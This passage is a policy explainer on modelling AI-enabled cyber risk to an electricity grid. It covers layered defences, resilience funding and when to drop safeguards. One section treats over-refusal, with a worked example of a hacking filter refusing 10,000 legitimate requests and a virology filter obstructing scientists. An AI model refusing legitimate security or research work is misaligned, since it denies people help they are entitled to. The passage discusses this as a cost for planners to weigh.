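Small errors in the estimates multiply together. If each of the four chances in the electricity example could be half or double the planner's estimate, the answer could be anywhere from 0.04 to 9.6 disasters a year. The four estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low by chance, but they could be if one mistaken belief, for instance about how good AI models are at hacking, influenced every estimate.

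Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show how difficult this is in practice. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack using the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. For one of the nine, they asked nine security experts to estimate how much AI would change these factors, let them discuss their differences and asked them again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers also used language models to produce estimates on a larger scale, and these often put the increase in quantities due to AI lower than the experts' estimates did.

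In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk. No single factor explained most of the increase across all the models, which is some evidence against relying on one kind of defence. But the researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish them partly to help experts pinpoint where they disagree.

Rough numbers are more reliable for comparing plans than for predicting disasters. In the electricity example, halving access to models halves the risk whether the true starting risk is 0.04 or 9.6. A planner also doesn't need to know exactly how often the shared fault occurs. The fault causes more disasters than everything else combined if it defeats the strengthened defences in more than about three campaigns in 10,000, so the planner can ask the engineers whether a rate that high seems plausible.

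Past attacks may not provide enough evidence to answer this question. If there are 100 relevant campaigns a year, a fault that leads to disaster in one campaign in a thousand, on average, has a 37% chance of causing none in ten years. Planners would learn more by tracing which systems depend on the supplier, and then switching its software off in a test, than by waiting for an attack.

Planners also have to estimate how much harm would occur without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the harm on each route by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage per success. It then subtracts the harm expected without AI and adds up the differences. The electricity example left this out by assuming that attackers need a capable model. If attackers without one could still get into a network a quarter as often, the country would start with 0.75 disasters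 a year, and halving access would reduce them by only 30%, because attackers who lost access would still sometimes succeed.

All these methods work best for attacks with a clear sequence of steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues don't claim that theirs works for harms that build up gradually through many effects, such as disruption to the labour market. The slow transfer of important decisions to AI systems, which Bernardi and colleagues treat as a form of loss of control, may be equally hard to describe in terms of a number of attempts and a chance of success.

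### What a layer is worth, and who pays for it

In the simple model, halving a factor always halves the risk, but the number of disasters this prevents depends on which other layers exist. Suppose each disaster costs the country $10 billion. If restricting models is the only measure, it prevents 0.3 disasters a year, worth $3 billion. If the government has already strengthened the other three defences, and they have no shared fault, the same restriction prevents only 0.015 disasters a year, worth $150 million. A government that values each layer as if it were the only one will spend too much overall.

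The people who could install a layer often receive little of its benefit. If a blackout costs the country $10 billion but the electricity company only $500 million, the company has a financial reason to spend at most a twentieth of what the protection is worth. Bengio and colleagues expect this to cause underinvestment. Governments could offer tax credits, promise to buy protective products, or make companies liable for more of the damage. Liability has limits, though, because a company can go bankrupt long before it has paid for a catastrophe.

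Public money for resilience is still modest in some places. Bengio and colleagues report that AISI's grants for protecting societal systems total at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to AI resilience and other causes.

A plan that leaves all protection to hospitals and electricity companies would let AI companies create risks that others have to manage. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) warn that talk of resilience can make a technology's spread seem inevitable and shift responsibility to the people it affects. They adapt Gandhi and colleagues' framework to companies that offer AI agents to customers, including those that don't train frontier models.

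Under this approach, a company makes society more vulnerable as more essential services depend on its agents. It can help society cope by giving customers tools to notice failures and recover from them, and help it adapt by testing its agents aggressively, publishing what goes wrong and limiting their use in critical work. Simons and colleagues applied this approach to Microsoft's public documents. Such documents are a reasonable place to start, but they can describe an excellent monitoring tool that few customers have switched on.

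### The burden on legitimate users

Most people affected by a restriction on AI models have no wish to attack anyone. Suppose a filter refuses 90% of malicious requests about hacking and only 1% of legitimate ones. If it receives 100 malicious requests and a million legitimate ones, it will refuse 90 malicious requests and 10,000 legitimate ones.

That might still be worthwhile if the malicious requests could lead to a blackout and the legitimate users lost only a few minutes. It would be much harder to justify if those users were security staff responding to an attack. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a filter on virology could similarly obstruct students and scientists trying to fight disease. Planners should include these burdens on legitimate users when they compare layers, although they are easy to miss because a refused customer may just give up.

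Bernardi and colleagues favour adaptation partly because it lets people keep using a capability that can also do harm. But some forms of adaptation restrict people too. If social media companies required every user to prove they are human, even people with good reasons to hide their identity would have to comply. A second login check is a much smaller burden and probably a better place to start.

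### When to drop a layer

A layer that was worth its cost when a government introduced it may not stay that way. Suppose restricting models costs legitimate users in the electricity example $500 million a year. The restriction is well worth that while it is the only measure, but once the government has strengthened the other three defences, it prevents only $150 million of damage a year and seems worth dropping. If those three defences share the supplier's fault, however, the restriction prevents 0.065 disasters a year, or $650 million of damage. The government should then keep it, but would drop it if it hadn't looked for shared causes.

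A company shouldn't remove a safeguard such as manual switches just because it hasn't been used. If crews can't restore power with the switches in a drill, the company should repair or replace them, and until then nobody should count them as protection.

A restriction is worth dropping if attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model, because it then burdens customers without protecting anyone. A safeguard is also worth dropping if it raises the total risk by hiding faults or making staff careless, even if it costs nothing.

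Some of these changes can happen quickly, so a plan needs reviews triggered by events as well as scheduled ones. The government in the example could review its plan whenever somebody publishes a much more capable model, several companies adopt the same supplier, or a drill fails. It should also review the plan every few months. Since open-weight models can catch up within months, an annual review could come after the restriction had stopped working.

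The plan should also specify what happens if nobody completes the review. Automatic expiry prevents a pointless restriction from staying in force, but it could also end a useful one because parliament was too busy to renew it. It makes more sense to keep a cheap safeguard against a very large loss until someone decides to end it. For a costly restriction, the government could require a fresh decision by a fixed date, early enough to leave time for a replacement. An electricity company replacing manual switches with an automatic system, for instance, should run both until the new system has worked in a drill with the company's main network switched off.
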